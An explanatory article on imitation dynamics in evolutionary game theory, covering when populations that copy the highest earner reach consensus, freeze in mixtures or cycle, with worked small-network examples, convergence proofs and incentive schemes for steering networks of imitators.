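# Imitation dynamics in networked games: when copying the highest earner leads to consensus and when it cycles

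## What does it mean to imitate the highest earner in a game?

Imitation dynamics are mathematical models of populations whose members choose strategies by copying. Each agent plays a game with others and collects a payoff. From time to time, it compares the strategies and payoffs of some of the others and copies one that earned more. The models belong to evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread and shrink in a population over time. An agent may represent a person deciding whether to have a flu shot, a firm deciding whether to add a feature to its product, or something that cannot think, such as a cell. Fu and Ramazi (2020), in *Asynchronous Decision-Making Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, suggest an application to cancer. When a cell dies and another cell's offspring replaces it, the effect is the same as if the dead cell had copied the one that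 reproduced better.

The main question about these models is what the population does in the long run. Everyone may end up using the same strategy, agents may stop switching while several strategies are still in use, or they may keep switching forever. The outcome depends on the game, who plays with whom, the exact copying rule and the order in which agents revise their strategies.

### The games

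Most of the theory concerns games between two players with two strategies, A and B. Four numbers describe such a game from one player's side:

| | Opponent uses A | Opponent uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses A | R | S |
| Agent uses B | T | P |

The agent's own strategy picks the row and the opponent's picks the column, so an agent that uses A against a B-user receives S.

In a prisoner's dilemma T > R and P > S, so B earns more than A whatever the opponent does. Textbooks add the condition R > P, which creates the dilemma, because two players who each follow their own advantage both use B and earn less than if they had both used A. A then usually stands for cooperation and B for defection. In a coordination game R > T and P > S, so an agent does best to match its opponent, as when choosing which side of the road to drive on. In an anticoordination game T > R and S > P, so an agent does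 best to differ from its opponent. The standard example is snowdrift, in which two drivers are stuck behind the same drift. Each would rather the other shovelled, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck.

All these definitions compare payoffs down a column, which shows what an agent would gain by changing its own strategy while its opponent's stays fixed. A copying agent instead reacts to what other agents earn, which depends on whom those agents meet, so the relevant comparison is along a row. An agent is opponent-coordinating if R ≥ S and P ≥ T, meaning that, whatever it plays, it earns at least as much against an opponent that plays the same strategy as against one that plays the other. Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022), in *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations*, distinguish the two kinds of condition, since a game can satisfy one without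 the other. For example, R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0 give a coordination game, but the agent is not opponent-coordinating because a B-user earns 3 against A and only 2 against another B-user.

### Who plays with whom

In most models a network decides who meets whom. Each agent sits at a node, uses the same strategy against every neighbour, and adds up the results. If $N_i$ is the set of agent i's neighbours and $\pi^i(x_i, x_j)$ is its payoff from using $x_i$ against $x_j$, its total is

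$$u_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \pi^i(x_i, x_j).$$

The superscript on π allows different agents to have different payoff matrices. Agents with the same matrix form a type.

Agents compare total earnings, not the average per encounter, so an agent with many neighbours can earn a lot from a strategy that does poorly on average. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each neighbour it matches and 0 for each it doesn't. An agent that matches four of its ten neighbours earns 4, while an agent that matches all three of its neighbours earns 3. A third agent comparing the two will copy the first.

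The simplest case does without a network. In a well-mixed population everyone plays against, and can observe, everyone else. If $n_A$ of the n agents use A, and all share one payoff matrix, then each A-user and each B-user earns

$$u_A = R\,n_A + S\,(n - n_A), \qquad u_B = T\,n_A + P\,(n - n_A).$$

These sums include a round that each agent plays against itself. The convention is a little odd, but it keeps the algebra simple. Fu and Ramazi use it, as does *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026). The extra round hardly matters in a large population.

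### Three copying rules

Under highest-earner imitation, a revising agent adopts the strategy of whoever earned the most among the agents it can see, including itself. The rule is also called unconditional imitation or imitate-the-best. On a network, the agent sees itself and its neighbours, as in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks* (2017). In a well-mixed population, everyone sees the same top earner, so any agent revising at a given moment would adopt the same strategy, apart from ties. The rule needs a convention for ties between strategies. Fu and Ramazi let an agent keep its strategy if some top earner uses it, while Aghaeeyan and Ramazi have the agent choose strategy A whenever both strategies share the top payoff.

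Proportional imitation is more hesitant. The agent picks one other agent at random, from among its neighbours if there is a network. If that agent earns no more, nothing happens. If it earns more, the first agent copies it with probability

$$\frac{u_j - u_i}{\Phi},$$

where Φ is a constant large enough to keep the fraction at or below 1, typically the largest payoff gap that the game and the network allow. With Φ = 10, an agent that earns 2 and happens to look at one that earns 5 will copy it three times in ten. The rule may look arbitrary, but Schlag (1998), in *Why Imitate, and If So, How?*, derived it. He asked how individuals of limited rationality should choose between actions of unknown value when they can watch one another, and arrived at this prescription: change only by imitating, never copy someone who did worse, and copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to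 the difference. In a very large well-mixed population the average motion under this rule follows the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average.

Both of these rules replace one strategy with another outright. Gradual imitation applies to agents that hold a mixed strategy, that is, a probability for each of the available strategies. Griffin, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2019), in *Consensus and Information Cascades in Game-Theoretic Imitation Dynamics*, let each agent move part of the way towards its better-paid neighbours:

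$$x^i(t+1) = x^i(t) + \alpha \sum_{j \in N_i} \kappa_{ij}\,\bigl(x^j(t) - x^i(t)\bigr).$$

Here $x^i$ is agent i's mixed strategy and α, between 0 and 1, is a learning rate. The weight $\kappa_{ij}$ is neighbour j's payoff lead over i divided by the sum of all such leads, and neighbours that earn no more than i get no weight. (The full model also lets an agent favour some neighbours over others.)

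Say an agent uses A with probability 0.2 and earns 2. One neighbour earns 3 and uses A with probability 0.4, another earns 5 and uses A with probability 0.8, and a third earns 1. Only the first two earn more than the agent, by 1 and 3, so their weights are ¼ and ¾, and the target is ¼ × 0.4 + ¾ × 0.8 = 0.7. With α = 0.1, the agent moves a tenth of the way to the target and now uses A with probability 0.25. Because the weights always add up to 1, the step would be the same if the leads were 0.01 and 0.03. Only the relative sizes of the leads matter, which makes this rule different from proportional imitation, even though Griffin and colleagues also call their rule "proportional".

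None of these rules allow an agent to copy someone who earns less than it does. Other rules do, including the Moran and Fermi rules in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008).

A copying rule must also specify when agents revise their strategies. Under asynchronous updating, one agent revises at a time, usually in random order. Fu and Ramazi describe agents with separate clocks, each revising when its own clock ticks. Under synchronous updating, all agents revise at once, using payoffs from the same round. Griffin and colleagues use synchronous updating for gradual imitation, and *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) uses it for proportional imitation. Cimini (2014), in *Evolutionary network games*, takes an intermediate approach, letting a fixed fraction of the players revise in each round.

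### Imitation and best response

The usual rule in economics is best response, in which the revising agent picks the strategy that would give it the highest payoff against what the others are playing now. This is short-sighted, since it assumes nobody else will change strategy, but it at least uses the agent's own payoffs.

A best responder must know its own payoff matrix and its neighbours' current strategies, but not what anyone else earned. An imitator must see both strategies and earnings, but it need not know its own matrix, or even that it is playing a game. Imitation takes far less reasoning, as *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences* (Mazzoli and Sánchez, 2017) acknowledges, but it can require more information. In one part of that study, agents know only how many neighbours they have and how preferences are spread through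 the population. Best responders can still act on an estimate, but imitators have nobody to copy, so the study leaves imitation out of that part.

The update rules can lead to different outcomes even in a network of two agents. Suppose each agent earns 1 if they match and 0 if they differ, and one uses A while the other uses B. Both earn 0, and neither sees anyone earning more, so they stay mismatched forever under highest-earner or proportional imitation, as Raducha and San Miguel (2022) point out in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*. Under best response, the first agent to revise switches, and both earn 1 from then on.

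Researchers call copying boundedly rational because it rests on the doubtful inference that a strategy that pays well for one agent will also pay well for the copier, who may be of a different type. Suppose one agent earns 10 from A whatever the others do, and a second earns 1 from A and 2 from B. If the second copies the first, its payoff falls from 2 to 1, and it never switches back as long as the first stays with A. Fu and Ramazi give the more familiar example of graduate students who take up the research area of the most successful scholars, though their own abilities may lie elsewhere.

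Copying the highest earner can lower an agent's payoff even when all agents are of the same type, because they have different neighbours. In the earlier game, where matching pays 1, suppose an agent using A has three neighbours: two A-users with no other connections, and one B-user connected to three other B-users. The agent earns 2, the two A-users earn 1 each, and the B-user earns 3. The agent therefore copies B, and its payoff falls to 1. The two A-users now earn 0 while the agent earns 1, so they also copy B. This raises the agent's payoff to 3, but the rule does not guarantee such a recovery.

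Sakhaei and colleagues also consider a corrected rule, rational imitation, under which an agent copies the top earner only if doing so would raise its own payoff. This rule requires the agent to have both kinds of knowledge.

### Where copying can stop

An imitator can only adopt a strategy that somebody is using. If everybody uses A, there is no B-user to copy, so B can return only if an agent picks it without copying. Every consensus is therefore a resting point under all three copying rules, in every game and on every network. Similarly, under gradual imitation, if nobody gives B a positive probability, nobody ever will. Mistakes in copying do not bring B back either. Cimini lets agents occasionally copy a neighbour that earned less, and each consensus is still an absorbing state, which the process cannot leave.

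A consensus persists under copying, whether or not it is a good outcome, because agents have no other strategy to copy. A state in which no agent would change under a copying rule is called an imitation equilibrium. The usual benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent could earn more by changing its own strategy alone. The resting states of error-free best response are exactly the Nash equilibria, but an imitation equilibrium may or may not be a Nash equilibrium. Every consensus is a Nash equilibrium in a coordination game, but none is in an anticoordination game, because a lone deviator would gain.

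Imitation can lead to a bad outcome, as in Cimini's best-shot game. Each player decides whether to contribute to a local good at a cost c between 0 and 1, and receives a benefit of 1 if they or a neighbour contribute. A free-rider next to a contributor earns 1 while the contributor earns 1 − c, so contributors copy free-riders and not the other way round. In Cimini's equations for proportional imitation, any mixed population ends up with no contributors. Everyone then earns 0, although any single player could earn 1 − c by contributing. The simulations in *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games* (2014) reached the same outcome on every type of network tested.

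A population can also stop changing while both strategies are still in use. Fu and Ramazi prove that, in a well-mixed population of highest-earner imitators, this requires at least one A-user and one B-user to share the top payoff, which is hard to meet. A lasting mixture is much easier to reach on a network, because each agent compares payoffs only within its own neighbourhood. Raducha and San Miguel simulated 1,000 agents, each with ten neighbours, playing the game in which matching pays 1. Highest-earner imitators froze in a mixture of the two strategies, while best responders and proportional imitators quickly reached consensus.

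The remaining possibility is that the population never settles into a single state. Fu and Ramazi use the term "fluctuation set" for a minimal set of states that the population keeps revisiting and never leaves.

### Five agents, then four

Very small populations can produce all three outcomes. One example is a well-mixed population of five agents who revise their strategies one at a time by copying the highest earner, with self-play included in the payoffs. In the matching game (R = P = 1, S = T = 0), each agent earns the number of agents that use its own strategy. In the differing game (R = P = 0, S = T = 1), it earns the number that use the other one.

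| Users of A | Matching pays: A-user earns | Matching pays: B-user earns | Differing pays: A-user earns | Differing pays: B-user earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the matching game starts with three A-users, who each earn 3, and two B-users, who each earn 2. If an A-user gets the turn, nothing changes. If a B-user gets the turn, that user switches to A, which widens A's lead by changing the payoffs to 4 and 1. The last B-user also switches when its turn comes, and the population reaches consensus on A, the initial majority's strategy.

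In the differing game, each switch makes the copied choice earn less than the other. From the same split of three A-users and two B-users, the A-users earn 2 and the B-users earn 3, so the next A-user to revise moves to B. The two remaining A-users then earn 3 and the three B-users earn 2, so the next B-user to revise moves to A. The number of A-users alternates between 2 and 3 forever.

Both of the states it alternates between are Nash equilibria. At the 3–2 split, an A-user earns 2. If it moves to B, it leaves two A-users behind and again earns 2. A B-user that moved to A would drop from 3 to 1. Nobody can gain by moving, but the imitator sees a B-user earning 3, moves, and gets 2. A best responder that accounted for the effect of its own move would stay. One that took the current shares as fixed would expect 3 and make the same mistake as the imitator. This fits Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's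 remark that finite populations of best responders who gain from disagreement either settle or fluctuate between two adjacent states.

Sakhaei and colleagues describe a similar but even smaller example, with three agents. Each agent, on its turn, takes the less common of two colours. After at most one step, the population switches forever between having one Blue agent and having one Red agent. These agents can leave a consensus, whereas three imitators that all began with Red would stay Red.

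With one fewer agent, the differing game stops changing. When four agents are split 2–2, everyone earns 2. The top earners include users of both strategies, so under the rule of Fu and Ramazi everyone keeps its strategy. A 3–1 split also becomes 2–2, because the three earn 1, the odd one out earns 3, and one of the three switches. The 2–2 split is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that left its pair would earn 1. Four agents in the matching game also rest at 2–2 and earn 2 each, but an agent that switched would join a group of three and earn 3. It keeps its strategy only because no agent it can see earns more.

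Whether the four agents stay at 2–2 depends on the rule for ties. Under Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's convention, a B-user in the differing game switches to A at the tie. The three A-users then earn 1 each while the remaining B-user earns 3, so one A-user switches back, and the four agents alternate between 2 and 3 users of A, as the five did. In the matching game, the same convention leads from the 2–2 split to consensus on A.

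If agents keep their strategies in a tie, any population in the differing game that doesn't start in consensus settles at an equal split when its size is even and alternates around one when its size is odd. Fu and Ramazi find the same two outcomes whenever all agents share one anticoordination matrix. In one of their examples, the two strategies have equal payoffs at exactly 50 cooperators, and the population settles there. In the other, the payoffs would be equal at 50.5, and the number of cooperators alternates between 50 and 51.

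## In which networks is copying the highest earner sure to settle?

Agents that copy the highest earner are sure to settle if each earns more from a neighbour playing the same strategy than from one playing the other. Cao, Riehl and Ramazi (2022), in *The lower convergence tendency of imitators compared to best responders*, proved this for two-strategy games on networks of any shape, where agents revise their strategies one at a time and can have different payoff matrices.

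Every agent's payoff matrix must satisfy R > S and P > T. Such agents are the opponent-coordinating agents of the previous section, with strict inequalities. Riehl, Ramazi and Cao state this condition in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks* and also assume that no agent ever stops getting turns. The network then reaches an imitation equilibrium after a finite number of switches, whether the turns come at random, in a fixed rotation, or in an order an adversary picks to keep the network moving.

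The condition excludes many games. No anticoordination game can meet it, because these games have T > R and S > P, while the condition requires R > S and P > T. Together these would give T > R > S > P > T, which is impossible. The usual prisoner's dilemma also fails, since T > R > P. Some coordination games fail too, including the earlier example with T = 3 and P = 2.

In coordination games of that last kind, imitators with different payoffs can switch forever. Five agents are enough. Agents 1, 2 and 3 form a line, and agent 3 has two further neighbours with no other links. Agent 1 plays B, while agent 3 and its two extra neighbours play A. Agent 1 has R = 5, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, which is a coordination game but violates P > T. Everyone else earns 1 for each match and 0 for each mismatch. Agent 2, in the middle, never comes to rest:

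| Agent 2 plays | Agent 1 (on B) earns | Agent 2 earns | Agent 3 (on A) earns | Agent 2's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 | copy B |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | copy A |

When agent 2 joins agent 1 in playing B, agent 1's earnings fall sharply and B is no longer attractive. The other four agents never have a higher-earning neighbour playing the other strategy, so they keep their strategies.

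### Why the switching stops

When all agents are opponent-coordinating, a switch to one strategy makes that strategy more attractive to copy. Suppose one agent switches from B to A and no one else changes. Its neighbours playing A gain a match and earn more, while its neighbours playing B lose a match and earn less. In any neighbourhood, the best-paid A-player therefore earns at least as much as before, and the best-paid B-player earns no more than before. An agent that would have chosen A still will, and one that would have chosen B may now choose A. Riehl and colleagues call a network with this property A-coordinating. The same reasoning applies to a switch from A to B.

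This monotonicity alone doesn't prove that the network settles, because some agents may be switching to A while others switch to B. Sakhaei and colleagues give the example of a ring in which each agent copies the next, whatever that agent earns. These agents are monotone too, since a switch to A by others can only pull them towards A. But if three of them start with A, B and A and take turns in ring order, they cycle through the same six states indefinitely.

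Copying by earnings prevents such loops. To see why, list the earnings of all agents from highest to lowest. Suppose agent i switches from B to A because agent m, the top earner it can see, plays A. Three things follow:

- Agent m gains a match, so its earnings rise.
- Any agent that earned more than m is out of i's sight, so i's switch doesn't affect its earnings.
- Other agents may lose, perhaps including i, but none of them earned more than m.

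The first entry that changes in the sorted list therefore goes up, so every switch produces a list that comes later in dictionary order than the one before. A finite network has finitely many possible lists, and none can repeat, so the switching has to stop.

The same argument covers three or more strategies, as long as each agent earns most from a neighbour playing the same strategy. Monotonicity, however, can fail in these games. In a three-strategy example by Sakhaei and colleagues, an agent that would have chosen yellow chooses red instead, although nobody has left yellow, because changes elsewhere have made a red-player the top earner in its neighbourhood.

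### Settling without agreeing

An equilibrium need not be a consensus. Suppose there are two groups of four agents. Agents are linked to everyone in their own group, and a single link joins one border agent in each group. The first group plays A, the second plays B, and an agent earns 1 for each neighbour playing the same strategy. All eight agents then earn 3. Each border agent has one neighbour playing the other strategy, but that neighbour doesn't earn more, so nobody switches.

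Now suppose a match on A is worth 2 and a match on B is still worth 1. The A-players earn 6 each, and the border agent of the B group sees this and switches. It now matches only one of its four neighbours, so it earns 2. Its three neighbours in the B group have each lost a match and also earn 2. They see a tie and keep B, so the network again stops changing, with five A-players and three B-players.

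The sorted list of earnings has gone from 6, 6, 6, 6, 3, 3, 3, 3 to 8, 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2. The new list is later in dictionary order, although the total has fallen from 36 to 34. The agent that switched would earn 3 if it went back to B, so the network has moved from a Nash equilibrium to a state that isn't one.

The second freeze depends on a tie. If a match on A yields more than 1 but no more than 2, the border moves by one agent and stops. If it yields slightly more than 2, the agent that crossed over earns more than its three former partners. They copy it one after another, and all eight agents end up on A.

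### Imitators among best-responders

Best-responders also settle in coordination games. In the example of the two groups, add up the payoffs over all links, counting 2 for a match on A, 1 for a match on B and 0 for a mismatch. When a best-responder switches, this sum rises by exactly the agent's gain. It cannot rise forever, so the network settles. A quantity that rises with every switch is called a potential function. According to *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics* (2023), researchers have used potential functions to prove convergence in coordination games for populations of only imitators and for populations of only best-responders.

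It is harder to prove that mixed populations settle, because each kind of agent can lower the quantity that the other raises. When the border agent in the example copies A, the sum over links falls from 18 to 17. A best-responder playing A in the same position would switch back to B, which would raise the sum to 18 again but reduce the highest earnings in the network from 8 to 6. Neither the sum nor the sorted list of earnings rises under both rules.

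Sakhaei and colleagues found a way around this that needs no potential function. They consider two-strategy networks with any mixture of best-responders, imitators and rational imitators, who copy only when they would gain. Each agent's R and P must both be at least as large as its S and T. This combines the two kinds of coordination, since an agent gains both from matching its opponent and from being matched. If the turns come at random, and every agent's chance of getting the next turn stays above some fixed positive number, the network settles with probability one. (The rule for ties must also be monotone; keeping one's current strategy qualifies.)

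Their proof builds a series of turns that brings any such network to rest:

1. Number the agents and give the first one a turn. It is now content, meaning that it wouldn't switch if it got another turn.
2. Once the first q agents are content, give a turn to the next one. If it doesn't switch, the first q + 1 agents are all content.
3. If it does switch, say to A, monotonicity means that the first q agents can only follow it to A. At most q of them can do so, and enough extra turns will use up all these switches.
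4. Continue until everyone is content.

For three agents, the series is 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1. A random order will eventually contain the series for a network of any size, so the network will eventually settle if it hasn't already. The proof gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. For 20 agents, the series has 2,490 turns and would take an extremely long time to come up by chance, though a network can settle much sooner without it.

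A fixed rotation might never contain the series, as in the ring of copiers. *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics* gives a narrower result for mixed populations under such orders, covering lines, rings and sparse trees. Lines are easier because no new border between A-players and B-players can form inside a block. If an agent's neighbours all share its strategy, an imitator has nobody different to copy and a best-responder has no reason to switch. The paper also rules out the remaining danger, that existing borders move back and forth forever. It leaves the question open for networks in general.

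### When it pays to differ

Best-responders also settle in anticoordination games. If each mismatched link adds 1 to an agent's payoff, a best-responder switches only when doing so gives it more mismatched links. Each switch therefore raises the number of mismatched links in the network, until no agent can gain by switching.

Imitators can fail to settle in a network of three agents, but not in a smaller one. If two agents use different strategies and one earns less, that agent copies the other and they agree from then on; otherwise neither moves. Now suppose three agents form a triangle, and each earns 1 for every neighbour using the other strategy. If two play A and one plays B, the A-players earn 1 each and the B-player earns 2, so the next A-player to revise copies B. The remaining A-player then earns 2 and the B-players earn 1 each, so the next B-player to revise copies A. The agents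 keep switching in this way forever, like the three in the previous section who take the less common colour.

Three best-responders in the triangle would stop switching immediately, because each member of the pair has one neighbour on each strategy and would earn 1 either way. Cimini remarks of the best-shot game that imitation seems a poor way to choose when it is best to do the opposite of others.

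Imitators can settle even when agents earn more by differing from their neighbors. Removing one link from the triangle leaves a line of three agents. Suppose the middle agent plays A and both ends play B. The middle agent earns 2 and each end earns 1, so the first end to revise copies A. The middle agent and the remaining B-player then earn 1 each, and the agent that switched earns 0. It sees only the middle agent, which also plays A, so it stays on A even though returning to B would earn it 1. The line has settled, so the condition R > S and P > T, though sufficient for settling, is not necessary.

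Le and Ramazi (2021), in *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Best-Responders and Imitators*, describe the same contrast in anticoordination settings such as choosing stocks or spreading out a crowd, where best-responders reach an equilibrium but imitators quite likely don't. They also prove that a well-mixed population of both kinds of agent settles if and only if an equilibrium exists. Fu and Ramazi (2020), in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, suggest that imitators oscillate more often because of their limited rationality.

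Aghaeeyan and Ramazi note that a population of best-responders may also fluctuate if some gain from agreeing with the majority and others gain from disagreeing. This can happen with just two agents, if one earns 1 when they match and the other earns 1 when they differ. As best-responders they never stop switching, because one of them is always dissatisfied. As imitators they settle after at most one switch. When they differ, the agent that wants to match earns 0, sees the other earning 1 and copies it. The other agent then earns 0 but has no different choice to copy. Imitators are therefore less likely than best-responders to settle when all agents want to match or all want to differ, but not in every population. Lattices, and well-mixed populations whose members have different payoffs, can produce longer cycles than the triangle does.

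### Paying a network to change strategy

Riehl and colleagues studied how a planner who wants everyone to play A can use payments to A-players in a network of opponent-coordinating imitators that has already settled. The payments raise the earnings of A-players and leave those of B-players unchanged, so no one gains a reason to leave A. If some agents then switch to A, monotonicity makes A even more attractive. No agent switches from A to B, so a network of n agents settles after at most n switches.

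The order of turns doesn't affect which agents switch. If an agent switches to A under one order, then under any other order the agents that switched before it will also get their turns, move to A and stay there. The agent will eventually see A doing at least as well as under the first order, so it will switch too. Riehl and colleagues call this property unique convergence.

If the network doesn't start at rest, where it settles can depend on who moves first. In the earlier example of two groups of four, where every match pays 1, if the two border agents swap strategies, each disagrees with all its neighbours and earns 0, while the other members of its group each earn 2. If the A group's border agent then moves first, it returns to A and earns 4, because the other border agent is also playing A. That other agent now has a neighbour earning 4 with A, so it stays on A instead of switching back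 to B, and the network settles with five A-players. If the B group's border agent moves first, the network settles with five B-players.

If the network starts at rest, a planner can find out exactly what a set of payments will do by running one simulation, with the agents taking turns in any order. The planner can use such simulations to find the smallest uniform reward that is enough to meet a target, where every A-player receives the reward once for each of its neighbours. This smallest reward must equal a gap between what some B-player and some A-player could earn, divided by the A-player's number of neighbours. There are finitely many such values, so the planner can list them in order. A larger reward never brings fewer agents to A, so the planner can test the middle value, discard half the list and repeat. A list of a million values takes about 20 simulations.

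In the two groups of four, again with each group in agreement and every match worth 1, the critical reward is ¼ per neighbour. Any reward, however small, breaks the tie at the border, and the B group's border agent switches to A. It then earns 1 from its single match plus a reward for each of its four neighbours. Its former partners each earn 2, so they follow only if its total exceeds 2. Once all eight agents play A, the planner pays the reward at both ends of 13 links, or about 6.5 per round.

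Paying selected agents is much cheaper here. A very small payment to the A group's border agent gets its neighbour to switch to A. A payment of just over 1 to that neighbour then gets the other three to switch. The planner can stop paying once everyone plays A, because no B-players are left to copy.

In larger networks, it is hard to work out whom to pay. Cao's *Decision-Payoff Co-Evolutionary Dynamics in a Closed Loop for Population Games* describes the exact problem as computationally complex. Riehl and colleagues propose an approximate method called iterative potential-to-reward optimization (IPRO). For each A-player with a neighbour on B, it calculates the smallest payment to that player that would make at least one such neighbour switch. It then simulates the network until it settles and adds up how many neighbours each switching agent has, so that well-connected agents count for more.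 The planner pays the agent with the highest ratio of this sum to the payment, then repeats the process from the new equilibrium. A planner with a fixed budget stops when no further payment is affordable.

Riehl and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents scattered at random over a square, with links between those close enough together. They ran three sets of simulations, varying the size of the network, the density of its links and the differences between the agents' payoffs. The second and third sets used networks of 20 agents, small enough to find the best solution by exhaustive search. The mean payments needed to bring everyone to A were:

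| Whom the planner pays next | Varying size | Varying density | Varying payoff differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best solution, by exhaustive search | not computed | 0.063 | 0.116 |
| Highest ratio of effect to payment (IPRO) | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Agent needing the smallest payment | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0.119 |
| Agent with the most neighbours | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.120 |
| Highest-earning A-player with a neighbour on B | 0.052 | 0.067 | 0.121 |
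| Agent with the largest effect, whatever the payment | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.131 |
| Random agent | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.143 |

IPRO came within 2% of the best solution in both sets where exhaustive search was possible. Paying the agent with the most neighbours cost 3 to 5% more than the best solution, and tied with IPRO when size varied. Random choice cost 23% more than the best solution in one set and 37% more in the other. The payments needed fell sharply as links became denser, probably because more agents could see each high earner. Targeted payments were much cheaper than uniform ones, but the saving shrank as networks grew. The same researchers had found the opposite in networks of best-responders.

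IPRO's potential function is the number of A-playing neighbours, summed over all agents. Sakhaei and colleagues replace it with the number of agents that switch. They prove that unique convergence also holds for their mixed networks of imitators and best-responders, so a planner can use the method there too. It performs close to the optimum and about as well as the specialised methods.

Without the coordination condition, Riehl and colleagues think unique convergence is unlikely, and a planner may have to accept a weaker goal. One alternative is to adjust the payments as the population changes. *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks* (2026) does this separately for each agent, and in its simulations the adjustable payments cost less over time than a constant payment to everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best schedule depends on the payoffs.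 With R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1.5, a cooperator gives up 1.5 against a defector but only 1 against another cooperator, so the payments fall as cooperation spreads. With T = 3.5 and P = 1, a cooperator gives up 1.5 against another cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the payments have to rise.

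## When does gradual copying bring a whole network to one strategy?

Gradual copying brings a network to one strategy if, from some round onwards, the same agent is the only one without a neighbour with a higher payoff. Everyone else's strategy then converges to that agent's. Griffin and colleagues proved this for any game and any network when all agents revise at once.

If agent i uses A with probability $x_i$ and its neighbour j uses A with probability $x_j$, agent i's expected payoff from j is

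$$R\,x_i x_j + S\,x_i(1-x_j) + T\,(1-x_i)x_j + P\,(1-x_i)(1-x_j).$$

The agent's earnings are the sum of these payoffs over its neighbours. As before, α is the learning rate and $\kappa_{ij}$ is the weight that agent i gives to a higher-earning neighbour j.

### The imitation graph

In what Griffin and colleagues call the imitation graph, an arrow runs from each agent to every neighbour that earns more, showing who is copying whom in a given round. The arrows can't form a loop, because earnings rise along every arrow and an agent on a loop would have to earn more than itself. A path of arrows must therefore end at a leader, meaning an agent with no higher-earning neighbour. A leader keeps its strategy because it has nobody to copy, but it need not be the highest earner in the whole network.

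The simplest version of the theorem assumes that the imitation graph eventually stops changing, is connected and has one leader. (The last condition implies the second, since every path of arrows then ends at the same agent.)

Because there are no loops, it is possible to number the agents so that every arrow points to a higher number. Take three agents, where agent 3 is the leader, agent 2 copies agent 3, and agent 1 copies both. One round of copying multiplies the column of their A-probabilities by the matrix

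$$Q(t) = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\alpha & \alpha\kappa_{12}(t) & \alpha\kappa_{13}(t) \\ 0 & 1-\alpha & \alpha \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries below the diagonal are zero because no agent copies one with a lower number. The weights in the top row may change from round to round, but they always add up to 1.

An agent's gap is its distance from the leader. Agent 2 closes a fraction α of its gap in each round, so a share $(1-\alpha)^T$ remains after T rounds. Agent 1 does the same, except that part of its target is agent 2, which adds at most $T\alpha(1-\alpha)^{T-1}$ times agent 2's initial gap to agent 1's remaining gap. The power of 1 − α shrinks much faster than T grows, so both gaps approach zero. With α = 0.1, at most 0.03% of the larger initial gap remains after 100 rounds.

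The proof for n agents works the same way. Multiplying out the matrices for T rounds gives a sum in which each term records when an agent kept its strategy and when it copied. A chain of copying among the n − 1 followers can have at most n − 2 links before it runs out of higher numbers. Every remaining term therefore has at least T − n + 2 factors of 1 − α, and the gaps shrink at least as fast as a multiple of $T^{\,n-2}(1-\alpha)^T$. (The explicit bound in the paper leaves out the power of T and is too optimistic for long runs, but the conclusion still holds.)

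The network still reaches consensus if the arrows among the followers keep changing, as Griffin and colleagues note in a corollary. Among the agents that haven't yet taken up any of the leader's strategy, the one that earns most has a better-paid neighbour, since it isn't a leader. Any such neighbour must already have some of the leader's strategy, so the agent picks some up in the next round. After n − 1 rounds everyone has moved at least a fixed fraction of the way to the leader, and the same happens in every later stretch of n − 1 rounds. The argument also works with several permanent leaders, provided they all use the same strategy.

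If the leaders use different strategies, the range of strategies in the population still cannot widen, because each agent's new strategy is an average of existing ones. If everyone starts by using A between 30% and 60% of the time, for example, nobody ever leaves that range. With three or more strategies, the range becomes a convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every agent's strategy. The hull can shrink to a single point, as it does with one leader, or stop shrinking while it still has some width.

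### Who ends up leading

In a prisoner's dilemma on a complete network, where all agents are neighbours, the agent that cooperates least earns the most. It earns more than any other agent does against the same opponents, and it also earns more than the other agent when the two play each other. The others gradually move towards its strategy but never cooperate less than it does, so it remains the highest earner and the network reaches consensus.

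The consensus can be partial cooperation rather than full defection. If the least cooperative agent cooperates 40% of the time, everyone ends up cooperating 40% of the time. Any agent could then earn more by defecting, but none cooperates less than the others, so they have no example to copy.

An incomplete network can have more than one leader. Griffin and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma on Wayne Zachary's 1970s network of friendships among the 34 members of a karate club. The club later split into two factions around members 1 and 34, who had 16 and 17 friends. With R = 3, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 2, and random initial strategies, each member's strategy converged, but members 1 and 34 both became leaders with different strategies. Some of the other members copied only one leader and some copied both. This three-way division resembled the communities that a standard clustering method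 finds in the same network, and Griffin and colleagues suggest that imitation could be used to detect communities.

The two members with the most friends earned the most because payoffs add up over links and most encounters in this game give a positive payoff. Subtracting 6 from all four payoffs would leave the same prisoner's dilemma between any two players, but every link would then lower the totals of the players it connects, and the members with the most friends would earn the least. The number of links matters as much as the strategy, and whether links raise or lower a player's total depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale.

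In chicken, an anticoordination game, Griffin and colleagues used payoffs of 0 each if both drivers swerve and −10 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Links mostly reduced earnings, and members 1 and 34 earned the least. When these two started with one strategy and everyone else with the other, the majority drew them towards its strategy, but the runs did not reach a clear consensus.

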